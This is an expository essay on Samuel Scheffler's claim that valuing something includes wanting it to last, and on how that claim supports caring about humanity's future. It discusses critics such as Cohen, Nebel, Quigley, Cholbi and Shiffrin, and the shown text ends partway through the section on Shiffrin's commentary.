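# Samuel Scheffler on why valuing something means wanting it to last

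## What is it to value something, and why would that include wanting it to last?

Samuel Scheffler, a moral and political philosopher at New York University, holds that valuing something includes wanting it to last. He developed this view in two essays in *Equality and Tradition* (2010), in the Berkeley lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), which became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), and in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018).

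The view that valuing something includes wanting it to last matters mostly because Scheffler's argument about future generations relies on it. Philosophers who write on this subject tend to ask how much weight our decisions should give to the welfare of people not yet born. Scheffler starts instead from the things people already care about, and argues that anyone who cares about them already has strong reasons to want humanity to continue.

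### Valuing and believing valuable

Scheffler describes valuing, which is something a person does, as a syndrome of attitudes. His account leaves open what value itself is and what makes things valuable. When the interviewer Richard Marshall suggested to him that value is a syndrome of attitudes, Scheffler replied that this was not his view. He came to the topic while asking whether close relationships create special obligations. He found himself making claims about what it is to value a relationship, and wanted to understand what he was claiming.

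People believe many things valuable without valuing them, so valuing needs its own account. The philosopher Michael Smith held in 1992 that to value a thing is just to believe it valuable, as Kubala (2017) notes in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*. But a reader can sincerely judge the Icelandic sagas to be great literature, never open one, and feel nothing on hearing that a manuscript has burned. This need not be irrational. Valuing takes feeling and time, and people have limited amounts of both, but there is no such limit on how many things they can judge to be good.

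Scheffler's 2010 essay lists four elements of valuing, the belief included. Kubala illustrates them with opera. Someone who values operagoing has:

- a belief that it is good or worthwhile;
- a susceptibility to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the circumstances, such as ecstasy at the close of *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather stops a performance;
- a disposition to experience those emotions as merited, which a person who weeps at the third act and is embarrassed by the weeping would lack;
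- a disposition to treat certain facts about opera as reasons for action, so that a premiere counts in favour of staying in town that week.

In the last of the University of Oxford's *2015 Uehiro Lectures* (2015), where he tried out material for the 2018 book, Scheffler imagines valuing an antique rug that has been in his family for generations. He thinks he would then have reasons to look after it that other people do not have, and that he does not have for other antique rugs.

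Suppose a neighbour owns a rug of the same age and workmanship. The owner of the family rug can believe that the two are equally fine and still respond to them differently. Moth damage to the family rug upsets the owner, who regards being upset as a proper response, and the owner takes that rug to the restorer rather than the neighbour's. The owner may still have reason to help save the neighbour's rug from a fire, since anybody has reasons to protect a thing because of its worth. Valuing a thing adds attachment-based reasons to these, which a person has because of what he or she already values, loves or takes part in.

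Kubala disputes one part of Scheffler's account, that valuing something requires believing it is valuable. In Kubala's example, Rafael thinks professional sport is a waste of time, but gets caught up in the 2008 European football championship while living in Munich. He watches the matches in pubs and reads about the players. When Spain scores in the final, he is frustrated and thinks his frustration is appropriate. He still doesn't believe that following football is a worthy pursuit, but Kubala holds that he values football.

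If that is right, Scheffler's list is too demanding, but valuing is still linked to preservation, because the link depends on the emotions and the reasons. Kubala's other example is a viewer who is devoted to a trashy television show but sees no merit in it. Even this viewer would be upset if the network cancelled it. Whether something is actually worth valuing also matters, because a person who values something worthless may *see* reasons to save it without *having* any. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, accordingly states Scheffler's view as the claim that if we value something, and it is worth valuing, then we have reason to preserve it.

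### The doomsday scenario

Scheffler asked his Berkeley audience to suppose they each knew that they would live a normal life, but that a giant asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after their death. He asked how this knowledge would affect them for the rest of their lives and then, somewhat apologetically, answered for them.

Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent to the destruction caused by the asteroid just because they will not be there to see it. He infers that things other than our own experiences matter to us. He argues that the thought of the asteroid distresses us only because the destruction already matters to us. This is his reply to the objection that what troubles us is our present distress, which is itself an experience. He also thinks most people would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, "profound dismay", and that few would begin by weighing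 the good and bad consequences.

Much of the dismay would be horror at the sudden deaths of the people we love. Scheffler temporarily sets that horror aside because it is so strong that it can hide our dismay at losing the other things we treasure. He counts institutions, practices, activities and ways of life among these, as well as physical objects. We ordinarily grieve when we suddenly lose one of them, and the asteroid would destroy them all at once.

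Scheffler concludes from this that our attitudes have a conservative dimension. We want what we care about to flourish, and we are not indifferent to its destruction. He says there is "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it preserved. While we are alive, valuing a thing is similarly closely connected to seeing reasons to preserve it ourselves. We can't act on those reasons after we die, which is partly why people write wills and take part in traditions that will outlast them. Beyond such measures, they can only hope that the things they value will survive, and the doomsday scenario rules out that hope.

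Two things are conceptually connected when one follows from what the other is, as being unmarried follows from being a bachelor. A connection that only *approaches* this is weaker. It presumably allows exceptions, but each one needs explaining.

In the second of his lectures, Scheffler argues that valuing something is closely connected to wanting it to last because valuing stretches over time. A passing preference, such as one for sun tomorrow, carries no commitment. A person who values a thing sees reasons that extend into the future and change with how the thing is doing, and can be hurt by what happens to it. In Scheffler's terms, such a person has acquired a stake. Someone who values a rug will have reason to mend it next year if it tears, and will grieve if it burns. It is hard to see how that person could be indifferent to whether the rug lasted.

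This is a good argument, but it directly supports only caring how a thing *fares*. Scheffler moves within two sentences from wanting things to flourish to wanting them preserved. That step is sound only where lasting is part of faring well, as it plainly is for rugs, friendships and libraries. It becomes a problem for things that are supposed to end.

Scheffler admits that guesses about how we would feel in circumstances as strange as the asteroid scenario are unreliable and impossible to check. There are also rival explanations of the dismay. In *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, Cholbi (2015) points out that someone who thought only experiences had value could be dismayed too, out of sympathy for the last people alive, who will see their projects come to nothing and may die painfully. Cholbi also notes that Scheffler cautiously says that our reactions "suggest" or "highlight" features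 of our values, and reads Scheffler's later reply to the philosopher Seana Shiffrin as a partial retreat on how fundamental those features are to our reactions. The scenario probably works better as a reminder than as proof. Ordinary grief over things lost or destroyed already supports the claim about valuing without guesswork.

Scheffler uses "we" to mean himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many people that is. He mainly has in mind people who do not expect to live on after death. This restriction makes sense for reactions to the asteroid, since someone looking forward to heaven might react differently. It makes less sense for the claim about valuing. If wanting a thing to last is part of valuing it, or very nearly so, the claim should apply equally to religious believers, because they value things in the same sense.

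*Conservatism about value* is Scheffler's term for the disposition to preserve and sustain the particular things one values. It is not a political position, because what a person is disposed to protect depends on what that person values. Someone who treasures a trade union or a public health service has this disposition, as does someone who treasures a monarchy.

### Can we value a thing and be willing to let it end?

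Cholbi asks what conceptual connection Scheffler could have in mind, and first rules out two possibilities. "Valuable" cannot simply *mean* "such that we want to preserve it", because we can sensibly ask whether a thing we want to preserve is valuable. Valuable things and the things we want to preserve also aren't always the same. Childhood may be a valuable stage of life, yet it would be misguided to want to stay a child forever.

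That leaves an entailment, which could run in either direction. Cholbi labels the two versions with letters:

- (V) To value a thing is to want to act in ways that help to preserve it.
- (W) To want to act in ways that help to preserve a thing is to value it.

Cholbi then applies a standard test, which is that understanding a conceptual truth is enough to see that it is true. Someone who says "I value this, but I don't want to preserve it" has not obviously misunderstood the word "value", but if someone says "I want to preserve this, but I don't value it", we wonder where the wish could come from. Cholbi therefore finds (W) more plausible. This doesn't help Scheffler much, because he needs to infer wanting preservation from valuing, and (W) supports only the opposite inference.

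The case for (W) has a weakness. Cholbi defends it by saying that people who want to preserve a thing must believe it has value, in itself or for the sake of something else. But believing a thing has value is only one part of valuing it, as Scheffler uses the word. Nebel says he does not value opera or Slavic literature, yet thinks he has some reason to preserve them. Someone could act on that reason and want Slavic literature to survive without any emotional investment in it. On Scheffler's definition, that person wants to preserve something they do not value, so (W) is false.

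This does not answer the childhood counterexample to (V). Cholbi uses the example against a claim about what is valuable, but we can easily adapt it to valuing. Parents may treasure their daughter's childhood, be moved by it, think it right that they are moved, and arrange their lives around it, without wanting it to last forever.

Scheffler's wording in the second lecture is milder than (V). He writes that to value a thing is "normally" to see reasons for trying to preserve or extend it over time. There may be people who value a thing and do not care whether it survives past the moment, but these "must surely be very special cases". A counterexample or two therefore does no great harm to his claim, and childhood may not even be one. The parents would fight to stop illness or war from cutting it short, so they do care whether it lasts past the moment. They do not want it to go on for ever,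 but wanting a thing to last need not mean wanting that. Scheffler does not give this reply himself, though his wording leaves room for it.

Nebel prefers a different kind of conservatism, but he suggests another reply on behalf of views like Scheffler's. People who admire a chalk drawing on a pavement value it partly *because* it will fade. How we value something affects which reasons we see, so an admirer may be sorry when the rain comes and still see no reason to make the drawing permanent. Likewise, the parents treasure childhood as a stage of growing up, which it could not be if it never ended.

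Pleasures are harder to fit into Scheffler's view. A person can value a pleasure for its own sake and not grieve when it stops, as Tenen (2022) remarks in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, a paper on a different question. Nebel suggests two possible explanations. Perhaps we do not value bodily pleasures in the full sense, with the attachment and vulnerability that Scheffler's definition requires. Or perhaps we value the kind of pleasure and not the single episode. Someone who is unmoved when the taste of one peach fades might mind very much about losing the ability to taste peaches. The first explanation looks a little convenient, since it tightens the definition to exclude the awkward cases. The second is more persuasive, and it still links valuing to preservation, but of the kind of pleasure rather than the episode.

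All these replies make the reasons depend on *how* people value a thing, so knowing that they value it is not enough to tell whether they have reason to keep it going. One also has to know that they do not value it in the way they value a chalk drawing. This is a small concession for most of what Scheffler has in mind, because people do not value friendships, medical research or the institutions they have helped to build for being short-lived. He also needs only that they have some reason to preserve such things, which other reasons may outweigh.

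If we can value some things without wanting them to last indefinitely, Scheffler faces a greater difficulty with humanity as a whole, because an opponent can ask whether our species might be more like a childhood, something with a proper span. The strict reading, on which valuing something includes wanting it to last by definition, would have ruled that question out. But Scheffler is better off having to answer it, because a definition would hardly persuade anyone who doubted that humanity should go on.

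Cholbi raises a further doubt, which the weaker reading does not answer. Someone who cares only about bringing about as much good experience as possible can also speak of preserving valuable things, and mean only promoting them. Such a person wants there to continue to be rugs worth having because the world is better with them, and would exchange the family rug for an equally good one without feeling any loss. Scheffler's owner would feel a loss even if the replacement were slightly better.

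## Is it reasonable to protect what exists when something better could replace it?

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable would take its place. On this view, an owner can sensibly keep the family rug when a slightly better one is on offer, although she ends up with less value than was available.

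Suppose we have something worth 5 units of value. We can keep it and add a second thing worth 5, or we can destroy it and get something worth 10. We finish with 10 units either way, so someone who only wants as much value as possible is indifferent. A conservative in Cohen's sense prefers the first option, because the second destroys a particular thing that was worth having. Cohen distinguishes a bearer of value, meaning a particular thing that has value, from the amount of value it has. On his view, people who happily swap a fine statue for a slightly better one have treated the first statue as a mere container for beauty.

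The bias need not be strong. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, suggests treating it as a multiplier, so that a conservative values a familiar thing at, say, 1.2 times its actual worth. A thing worth 5 then counts as 6. Keeping it and adding something else worth 5 gives 11, while replacing it with something worth 10 gives only 10, so the conservative is no longer indifferent and prefers to keep and add. But if the only choice is between replacing the thing and keeping what we have, the conservative still prefers to replace it, because 10 is more than 6. The model is crude, because it turns loyalty to a thing back into a quantity of value, but it shows that a small bias is enough to favor adding over replacing when the two would otherwise be equally good.

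### From the value of things to our valuing them

Scheffler agrees with Cohen that particular things matter apart from the amount of value they have, but he does not think conservatism follows. His counterexample, which Quigley reports from the 2018 book, is Jill, a painter who wants to make new works. She isn't trying to maximise the amount of artistic value in the world, and she has no particular interest in preserving art. Quigley adds that Jill might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. She cares about particular paintings, but mostly about ones that do not exist yet, so caring about particular things does not by itself explain why existing things should get priority.

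Other philosophers doubt that Cohen's examples require a conservative principle. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that consequentialists, who judge acts by the value of their results, can explain many of these examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. A new statue may be worth less than it looks because it has no history.

O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), also finds the usual examples inconclusive and offers a cleaner one. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and vanishes at a certain moment. In the other, it begins to exist at that moment and lasts for ever. It exists for equally long in both, so a preference for the second history looks purely conservative. Quigley doubts that this preference explains much of our ordinary loyalty to things. Cohen thought that everyone sane has something of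 the conservative disposition, but we would hardly question the sanity of someone who had no preference between the two histories.

In the last of his 2015 lectures at the University of Oxford, Scheffler proposed looking at what it is for a person to value a thing, instead of at the value in the thing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Valuing a thing involves attachment to it.
2. Attachment requires acquaintance.
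3. Nobody can be acquainted, in the relevant way, with something that does not exist and never has.
4. So nobody can value things that have never existed in the way we value existing things.
5. People who value a valuable thing have reasons to act on its behalf, beyond those that its worth gives to everyone, and these usually include reasons to preserve it.
6. So people have special reasons to preserve existing things they value, and no matching reasons to create the things that might replace them.

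Scheffler uses "acquaintance" in an everyday sense and explains it mostly by example. We cannot value friendships we have not yet formed, or children we have not yet conceived, the way we value the ones we have. We can value our plans and hopes before they lead to anything, but those plans and hopes already exist.

Cohen and Scheffler therefore disagree about who has an extra reason to keep the statue when a better one could replace it. Cohen thinks everybody does, while Scheffler thinks the reason belongs to the people who value the statue. Scheffler's view also makes it easier to see why those people should regret losing it even if the total amount of beauty goes up, since people reasonably regret losing what they are attached to.

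Quigley thinks the acquaintance requirement is too strict. Someone might spend years designing a dream home, down to the decor. If we were to give this person a house, it would seem better to build that one than a different, slightly better one. Quigley concludes that people can be attached to things that have never existed, and would replace acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees.

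Scheffler could reply that the attachment is to the design, which does exist. But this attachment seems to give a reason to build something new, which is hard to reconcile with step 6. On Quigley's version, we would still usually favour existing things, because it is much easier to become familiar with a house we live in than with one we imagine. The bias towards what exists becomes a strong tendency with exceptions, which is probably all Scheffler needs.

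### Is this just status quo bias?

Status quo bias is a tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which in 1985 replaced its formula with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected to losing the old drink, though they did not dislike the taste of the new one. Many economists and philosophers assume that such preferences are irrational, and Scheffler's conservatism might seem to be another case of this bias.

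Scheffler replied in the lecture that he found it hard to see what the alternative would be. We would have to be as attached to our future friends as to our actual ones, and as attached to unwritten novels as to existing ones. "When it comes to attachment, temporal neutrality is not an option," he said. Temporal neutrality is the view that when something exists or happens should make no difference to how much we care about it. A critic could recommend giving up attachment altogether, but that would be an objection to attachment itself. It would not show that anything is wrong with forming attachments only to what exists or has existed.

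This answers one form of the charge, since nobody is at fault for failing to love a novel that does not exist. But it does not show that our existing attachments should affect our choices. Members of a hiring panel can be fond only of applicants they have met, yet they ought to put that fondness aside when they vote. A critic can similarly argue that when a town chooses between its old library and a better new one, the residents will naturally love the one they know, but perhaps should correct for that.

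So the impossibility of attachment to future things is not enough. Scheffler also needs the premise that attachments to valuable things give people real reasons, which he relies on in step 5. People who value a thing *see* such reasons, but they may not *have* them. The premise is very plausible for friendship, where someone who helps a friend before a stranger is not making the mistake that a biased panel makes. But it is plausible because of what friendship is like, and the point about acquaintance adds no support.

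This premise, or Cohen's version of it, lets a conservative answer a well-known test for irrational bias. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord ask people who oppose a change, such as an increase in human intelligence, whether they would welcome a change in the opposite direction. Those who oppose both must explain why the current level happens to be best. Nebel argues that a conservative can reply that changes in either direction could damage existing things of value, such as our present ways of life. This is a reason to refuse the improvement, though it may not be a strong enough one.

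Nebel does not claim that something's being current is in itself a reason to keep it. Suppose a genie offered to switch Britain to driving on the right, with no transition costs and no extra accidents. That Britain now drives on the left does not seem to be a reason to refuse. In the biblical story of Job, by contrast, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives him ten more children, but Job still has reason to regret the loss of the first ones. Nebel is working out what follows if conservatism is true, and says he offers no new argument for it.

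Quigley does try to justify conservatism. If it were only a feature of how people value things, we might do better to train ourselves out of it. Quigley draws on another idea in Cohen's essay, that we should accept some things as given. Cohen found the wish to master everything "repugnant, and, at the limit, insane". Quigley reads the idea more plainly, as saying that people who are always looking for improvements may be less happy than people who are content with what they have, even if the search goes well. Someone ready at any moment to trade a spouse for a similar but better one is missing out on something. Quigley admits that much of the contentment comes from not making the comparison, so turning down each improvement for the sake of one's own happiness would not work.

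This would give Scheffler his premise, but in a way that conflicts with his view of attachments. Quigley concludes that conservatism and maximising value do not really conflict, because a maximiser can count broken attachments as a harm and the disposition to form attachments as a good. Scheffler thinks the reasons attachments give us don't depend on that calculation. Quigley allows that people who agree with Scheffler can instead treat accepting the given as a virtue or a duty.

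Scheffler's later book *One Life to Lead* (2025) suggests another defence. It sets out an "attachment-sensitive" conception of what it means to lead a human life. According to Thomas Nagel's review in the London Review of Books (2026), Scheffler argues that special concern for the people close to us is not a bias, because it is part of valuing those relationships. Giving up attachment would make us less vulnerable to loss, but Scheffler regards it as an escape from life itself. If he is right, it can be reasonable to act on our attachments even when they do not make us happier.

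The later work also continues the attack on temporal neutrality. In *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* (2021), Scheffler disputes Henry Sidgwick's claim that equal concern for all parts of one's life is common sense. Most people would rather have had two hours of pain yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. In a passage that Esoteric Revue's *One Life to Lead* (2025) quotes, he is inclined to defend this preference more because it is "woven into the fabric of human life" than because any norm of rationality endorses it. He defends conservatism in a similar way. Neither Nagel's review nor the abstract of Scheffler's *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2025) mentions a change to the argument about acquaintance.

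Scheffler's conservatism is also fairly permissive. He said in the lecture that strong enough reasons of other kinds can outweigh our reasons to preserve what we value. He added that preserving is compatible with creating, since we can often make new things without neglecting old ones, and keeping something going, as conservators do, takes work and can take a lot of imagination. The two do conflict when the new library has to go on the site of the old one, and Quigley concedes that writers on conservatism, including Cohen, have said little about how strong the bias toward existing things should be.

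### Nebel's three kinds of conservatism

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel compares Cohen's view and Scheffler's with one of his own.

| View | What we have reason to preserve | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Existential (Cohen) | Existing things that are valuable for their own sake | Respect for those things |
| Attitudinal (Scheffler) | Things worth valuing that we do value | What valuing them involves |
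| Object-affecting (Nebel) | Things worth caring about for their own sake, when lasting is good for them | Concern for their good |

Nebel thinks Scheffler's view accounts for pavement drawings and sensory pleasures better than Cohen's does, because Scheffler can appeal to how people value them. If Cohen replied that a drawing would lose some of its value if someone made it permanent, he would be caring more about the drawing's value than about the drawing, which is what he objects to in the maximiser. His principle also implies, implausibly, that we have some reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a better one could replace it.

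Restoring lost things is a harder test. One of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving was All Souls College, Oxford. Nebel imagines that the college admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that we could still reverse these changes. Cohen's principle gives us some reason to keep the record label, provided it has some value, and no reason to bring back the old college. On Scheffler's view, our reasons favour restoration at first, because we are still attached to the old college and not yet to the new one. Those reasons may shift if we come to love the record label.

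Nebel then asks how we can be attached to something that is gone. If we are attached only to our memories of it, and that gives us reason to bring it back, then attachment to an imagined future should also give us reason to bring that future about, and the bias towards existing things would disappear. Scheffler could reply that it is enough to have once been acquainted with the college. His wording in the lecture allows this, since it excludes only what has *never* existed. But this reply covers only recent losses, and people also seem to value parts of our heritage that vanished before we were born.

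Nebel's main complaint is that Scheffler's view leaves out reasons to preserve things we don't value. For example, Nebel thinks he has reason to preserve Slavic literature, though he doesn't value it himself. He thinks he should protect what its readers love now even if a replacement would eventually leave them very slightly better off overall, so harm to the readers cannot explain why he should protect it. There may also be great artworks and ecosystems that nobody values. And if valuing something requires acquaintance with it, nobody can value a distant planet or a wilderness that no human has touched. Nebel thinks we would have reason to preserve these even if more beautiful ones would replace them.

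This complaint partly overstates what Scheffler denies. He accepts that everyone has some reasons to protect valuable things because of their worth, so he can say it would be wrong to let a wilderness burn for nothing. But he cannot easily explain why we should keep it if a slightly better one would take its place. Quigley doubts that a theory of conservatism has to explain this, because thoughts about remote planets are far removed from the everyday loyalty Cohen had in mind. That seems fair for planets, but it is less convincing for a forest that people could easily reach and happen to ignore.

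Nebel bases his own view on what is good for the thing that might be replaced. Some things, most clearly people, have what he calls *status-value*, which means that they are worth caring about for their own sake. If something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it, and it is usually better for it to continue than to end. But many philosophers hold that coming into existence cannot be better for a person than never existing, because if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Nebel extends this to anything that can fare well or badly. Concern for the good of such things therefore gives us reason to keep the ones we have, but no reason to create new ones, including replacements.

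Nebel argues that this reasoning leaves the case for preservation intact, even if existing is never better for a thing than not existing. We should compare a longer life with a shorter one, and a longer life can be better for the person who lives it. His principle also sensibly excludes things that aren't worth caring about for their own sake, such as the Nazi Party, even if lasting would be good for it. Pleasure is excluded too because, although it is worth having, we care about it for the sake of whoever feels it.

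The view does not mention attachment, so it can cover untouched wilderness and things nobody values. But it works best for people and animals, and it is much less clear that anything can be good *for* a rug or a sculpture. Nebel is inclined to think something can, since grinding up a sculpture seems bad for it. Quigley adds that the view has trouble with restoration. The old college has already been harmed, and the new institution may now have status-value, so Nebel's principle seems to favour keeping the new one. This problem does not show up in Nebel's examples because the replacements in them are plainly worse than the originals.

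Nebel offers his principle as one sufficient reason for preserving things, so a person can accept both it and Scheffler's, which seems the most sensible position. Strangers could have a reason to leave a forest standing because that is good for the forest, and the owner of an heirloom rug has a special reason to keep it even if nothing can be good or bad for a rug.

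## How does wanting to preserve what we value lead to wanting humanity to continue?

The owner of an heirloom rug can look after it only while alive. This is why Scheffler, in the 2012 lectures, calls death a problem for our conservatism about value. The owner can leave the rug to a daughter and show her how to mend it, but the daughter has to care enough to do so, and she will die too. Preserving something for centuries takes many people, most of whom the owner will never meet.

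### Traditions and the custodial chain

Scheffler thinks traditions are one of the main ways people deal with this problem. He defines them as "human practices whose organizing purpose is to preserve what is valued" beyond the lifetime of any one person or generation. Not everything we call a tradition fits this definition, since a family that eats pancakes every Shrove Tuesday may not be trying to preserve anything. But many traditions do, and they usually have far more resources for preserving things than an individual. People who take part can also think of their successors as sharing their values. Scheffler compares dying while one's friends are still alive to leaving a party early, and thinks belonging to a lasting group gives a similar comfort.

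In his 2010 essay "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler asks why a tradition should give anyone a reason to act. God and the Good Life's *Scheffler*, a university teaching page, reprints long passages from it. Suppose a village choir sings the same carol every Christmas Eve. If the singers do so only because people sang it before, they seem to have little reason to sing it, since we have no reason to repeat everything people have done. But if they sing it because it is beautiful, its beauty is the reason and the tradition adds nothing. So a tradition seems either to give us little reason to act or to add nothing to the reasons we already have. Scheffler calls this the reductive dilemma.

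Scheffler lists twelve considerations that can favour following a tradition. Several are practical, such as saving people the trouble of deciding everything afresh, but others concern preservation. People can value a tradition itself, much as they value a library or a cathedral, and then they have a reason to do something because the tradition calls for it. They can also see themselves as part of a "custodial chain" of people who inherit values and hand them on. Scheffler thinks this makes our lives seem more significant, because others kept these values going and passed them to us, and our deaths less significant, because others will carry on after us.

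This resolves the choir's dilemma. The singers received the carol from the people who sang it before them and have a part in handing it on. This gives them a reason that a visitor lacks, even if the visitor finds the carol just as beautiful. It is more than a reason to repeat the past, since people don't feel obliged to repeat everything their grandparents did.

In *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, Kumar (2018) objects that these considerations explain why people value tradition for its own sake but do not show that doing so is rational. Many of the considerations seem to make tradition useful as a means to something else, such as a stable sense of self. Kumar acknowledges that Scheffler expressly set aside whether reasons of tradition can ever be binding, so the objection identifies more a gap in the account than a mistake.

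The gap matters less for the argument about humanity than for a defence of tradition. Even if the singers value their choir only as a way of keeping the carol alive, they still need other people to take over from them. They also need the carol to be worth keeping, and handing it down does not guarantee that, since people can pass on cruel customs as faithfully as good ones.

Kumar also asks why the chain has to be a tradition. A family or a chain that crosses many cultures might serve as well. A novelist may learn more from foreign writers than from those of her own country, and Kumar suggests that a cosmopolitan's chain could extend to all of humanity. This is an objection to favouring a single tradition, but it helps Scheffler's later argument, which depends on people caring about more than their own group.

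### Four reasons to care about future generations

Scheffler's 2018 book gives four kinds of reasons for wanting humanity to survive and flourish, all based on attachment. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, list them as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity.

Our reasons of interest for wanting humanity to continue come from our stake in leading what Scheffler calls value-laden lives, in which we engage wholeheartedly in activities we value. Many of these activities depend on people living after us. Looking for a cure for cancer would have little point if nobody would be around to benefit, and Scheffler suspects that scholars and novelists would lose heart as well. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Susan Wolf replied that people facing extinction should eventually "snap out of it", since they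 could still create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other. If Wolf is right, fewer activities depend on the future than Scheffler thinks, though cancer research still does.

Scheffler argues that we have a personal interest in the existence of future people only because we already care about what happens after we die. A researcher working on a cure that may be a century away, for example, isn't motivated by the hope of living to see it. This is his response to the concern that it might seem selfish to want future people to exist so that our own lives go better.

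Scheffler also thinks that we love humanity itself. His evidence is a variation on the doomsday scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people are infertile and no baby has been born for 25 years. Scheffler thinks we would find this future catastrophic even if robots looked after the last generation in old age. Nobody dies early in this scenario, so horror at the sudden deaths of our loved ones can't explain our reaction.

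But infertility would also end every nation, religion and family line. In *Motivating future-oriented actions*, Westerink (2020) argues that the loss of our own groups may be enough to explain the despair. This would fit the political philosopher Avner De-Shalit's view that we care about the future of our own community because its members will carry on our ideas and values. To show that we care about more than this, Westerink imagines a world with only two communities, which have sometimes been rivals. A meteorite will destroy one, but its members can warn the other to flee. Westerink expects most people to think the doomed community has reason to want the other to survive.

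That seems right, but the example does not show that they want *humanity* to survive. The people in the other community are already alive, and ordinary decency is reason enough to warn them. In a better test, everyone in the other community would live out their lives either way, and the warning would affect only whether they could have children. Many people would probably still want the warning sent. If so, love of humanity explains this better than loyalty to one's own group does, though some of the wish may come from sympathy for people who could not have children.

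Reasons of reciprocity are harder to make sense of. Future people depend on us for the condition of the world they will live in. Scheffler argues that we depend on them too, because many of our activities would lose their value without them, and the prospect of their never existing would distress us. People who like to return benefits might therefore want to do something for future generations. Meijers and Wolters find it "a bit elusive" how this dependence produces a reason that isn't a moral one. The idea of returning a favour is also odd when future people have done nothing for us and help us only because we expect them to exist. Westerink reports that Scheffler himself doubts many people will notice the dependence, because we take humanity's survival for granted.

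Reasons of interest and reciprocity both depend on projects we already have, and love of humanity is an attachment to something that already exists. Meijers and Wolters suggest that love may be the fundamental reason, since we would invest less in projects that outlast us if we did not care about the people who come later. Love may underlie interest and reciprocity, but it is less clear that it underlies reasons of valuation, because a person who feels nothing for humanity as a whole may still be devoted to music.

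### From valued things to humanity

Reasons of valuation for wanting humanity to continue come from the other things we value. Singing, friendship, jokes and kindness would all vanish with humanity, or at least their human forms would, because there would be nobody to sing a song or get a joke. A rug might last a while longer in an empty house, but nobody would mend it or enjoy it.

Scheffler sums this up in a line quoted by Meijers and Wolters, "the future of humanity is the future of value". Taken literally, this is too strong, because forests and whales would survive us and would probably do better without us. Valuing only wild nature would give people no reason to want humanity to continue, and might give them some reason to want it gone, but hardly anybody values only wild nature.

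The argument can be set out in steps:

1. We value many things that can exist only while there are people, such as singing and friendship.
2. If we value something, we normally want it to last, including after our own deaths.
3. If humanity ended, these things would end.
4. So we have reason to want humanity to continue, provided these things are worth valuing.
5. Most of them also need more than bare survival, so we have reason to want future people to live in conditions in which they can flourish.

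The weakest point is the move from step 1 to step 2, because we can value friendship in more than one way. Someone may love two old friends and want those friendships to last, but they will end when the friends die, whatever happens to humanity. Strangers can form friendships in 2300 only if humanity survives, but those friendships don't exist yet, and Scheffler's own argument about acquaintance implies that nobody can be attached to them now. So it seems that humanity's survival wouldn't preserve any of the friendships we are attached to.

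Scheffler can reply that we also value friendship as a human practice, which exists now, is familiar to us, and can outlast everyone who currently takes part in it. For example, the members of the choir are attached to a particular carol and to the tradition of singing it, and if people sing it in two hundred years, the same tradition will still exist. An attachment to something that exists now can therefore give us a reason to care about people who do not exist yet. Scheffler admitted in the last of his 2015 lectures that this sounds paradoxical, since he bases concern for the future on a disposition that applies directly only to present and past things.

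This is a good reply for people who value the practice, and many do. Someone who teaches children to sing usually cares about singing in general, as well as about their own choir. But a person could love two friends, believe that friendship is valuable for everyone, and still feel nothing about its future. That person doesn't value the practice in Scheffler's sense. Unless they also love humanity, their only reasons to want it to continue are the weaker ones that come from the worth of friendship. So the argument works for most people because they value many things, and at least one of these is probably a practice they want to outlive them.

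### How long should humanity last?

In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler discusses this scene because Alvy's refusal seems to follow from Scheffler's own argument. If many of our activities would lose their value if humanity were about to end, why don't they lose it given that humanity will end in billions of years?

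Scheffler replies that it is evidently enough for us if humanity survives for "a healthy and indefinitely long period" after we die, even if it isn't immortal. He is not sure we have a reason to be satisfied with this. He suspects we just don't know how to fit billions of years into our thinking about what matters.

How long a future we should want depends on which of the four reasons we have in mind. A few centuries might satisfy our reasons of interest, since that could be long enough for medical research to succeed and for books to reach their readers. Reasons of valuation have no such time limit. Someone who values singing doesn't think it might as well stop after a certain year. They want an indefinite future, meaning one with no planned end, which is different from wanting singing to go on forever.

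Westerink argues that our reasons for wanting humanity to continue weaken with time, as future people come to have less in common with us. This seems plausible for many of those reasons. If we mainly care about a particular language or style of music, we may have little reason to mind what happens long after it has disappeared. Scheffler's account therefore gives strong support to wanting a long future, but weaker support to wanting an indefinite one.

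An opponent could still argue that humanity, like a childhood, has a proper span. But parents who accept the end of their daughter's childhood expect her to go on living as an adult. If humanity dies out, nobody goes on living afterward, unless some other kind of being takes our place.

### What if our successors value different things?

Even if humanity lasts, people may stop singing the carol. They may come to value things we can't imagine, or things we dislike. The numbered argument gives us little reason to want such people to exist, because they wouldn't preserve much of what we value.

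Seana Shiffrin takes up this problem in "Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?", her commentary in *Death and the Afterlife*. This summary relies on the reading notes *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), which cover both her commentary and Niko Kolodny's. Shiffrin agrees that valuing is connected with wanting things to last, but thinks the connection is less simple than Scheffler makes it, because some valuable things should end and values change. She thinks doomsday would dismay us because people would no longer value anything or act on reasons at all, and because valuable things would disappear "for no reason or for bad reasons". Seeing old values give way to new ones can also be hard, but she does not think that explains the dismay.

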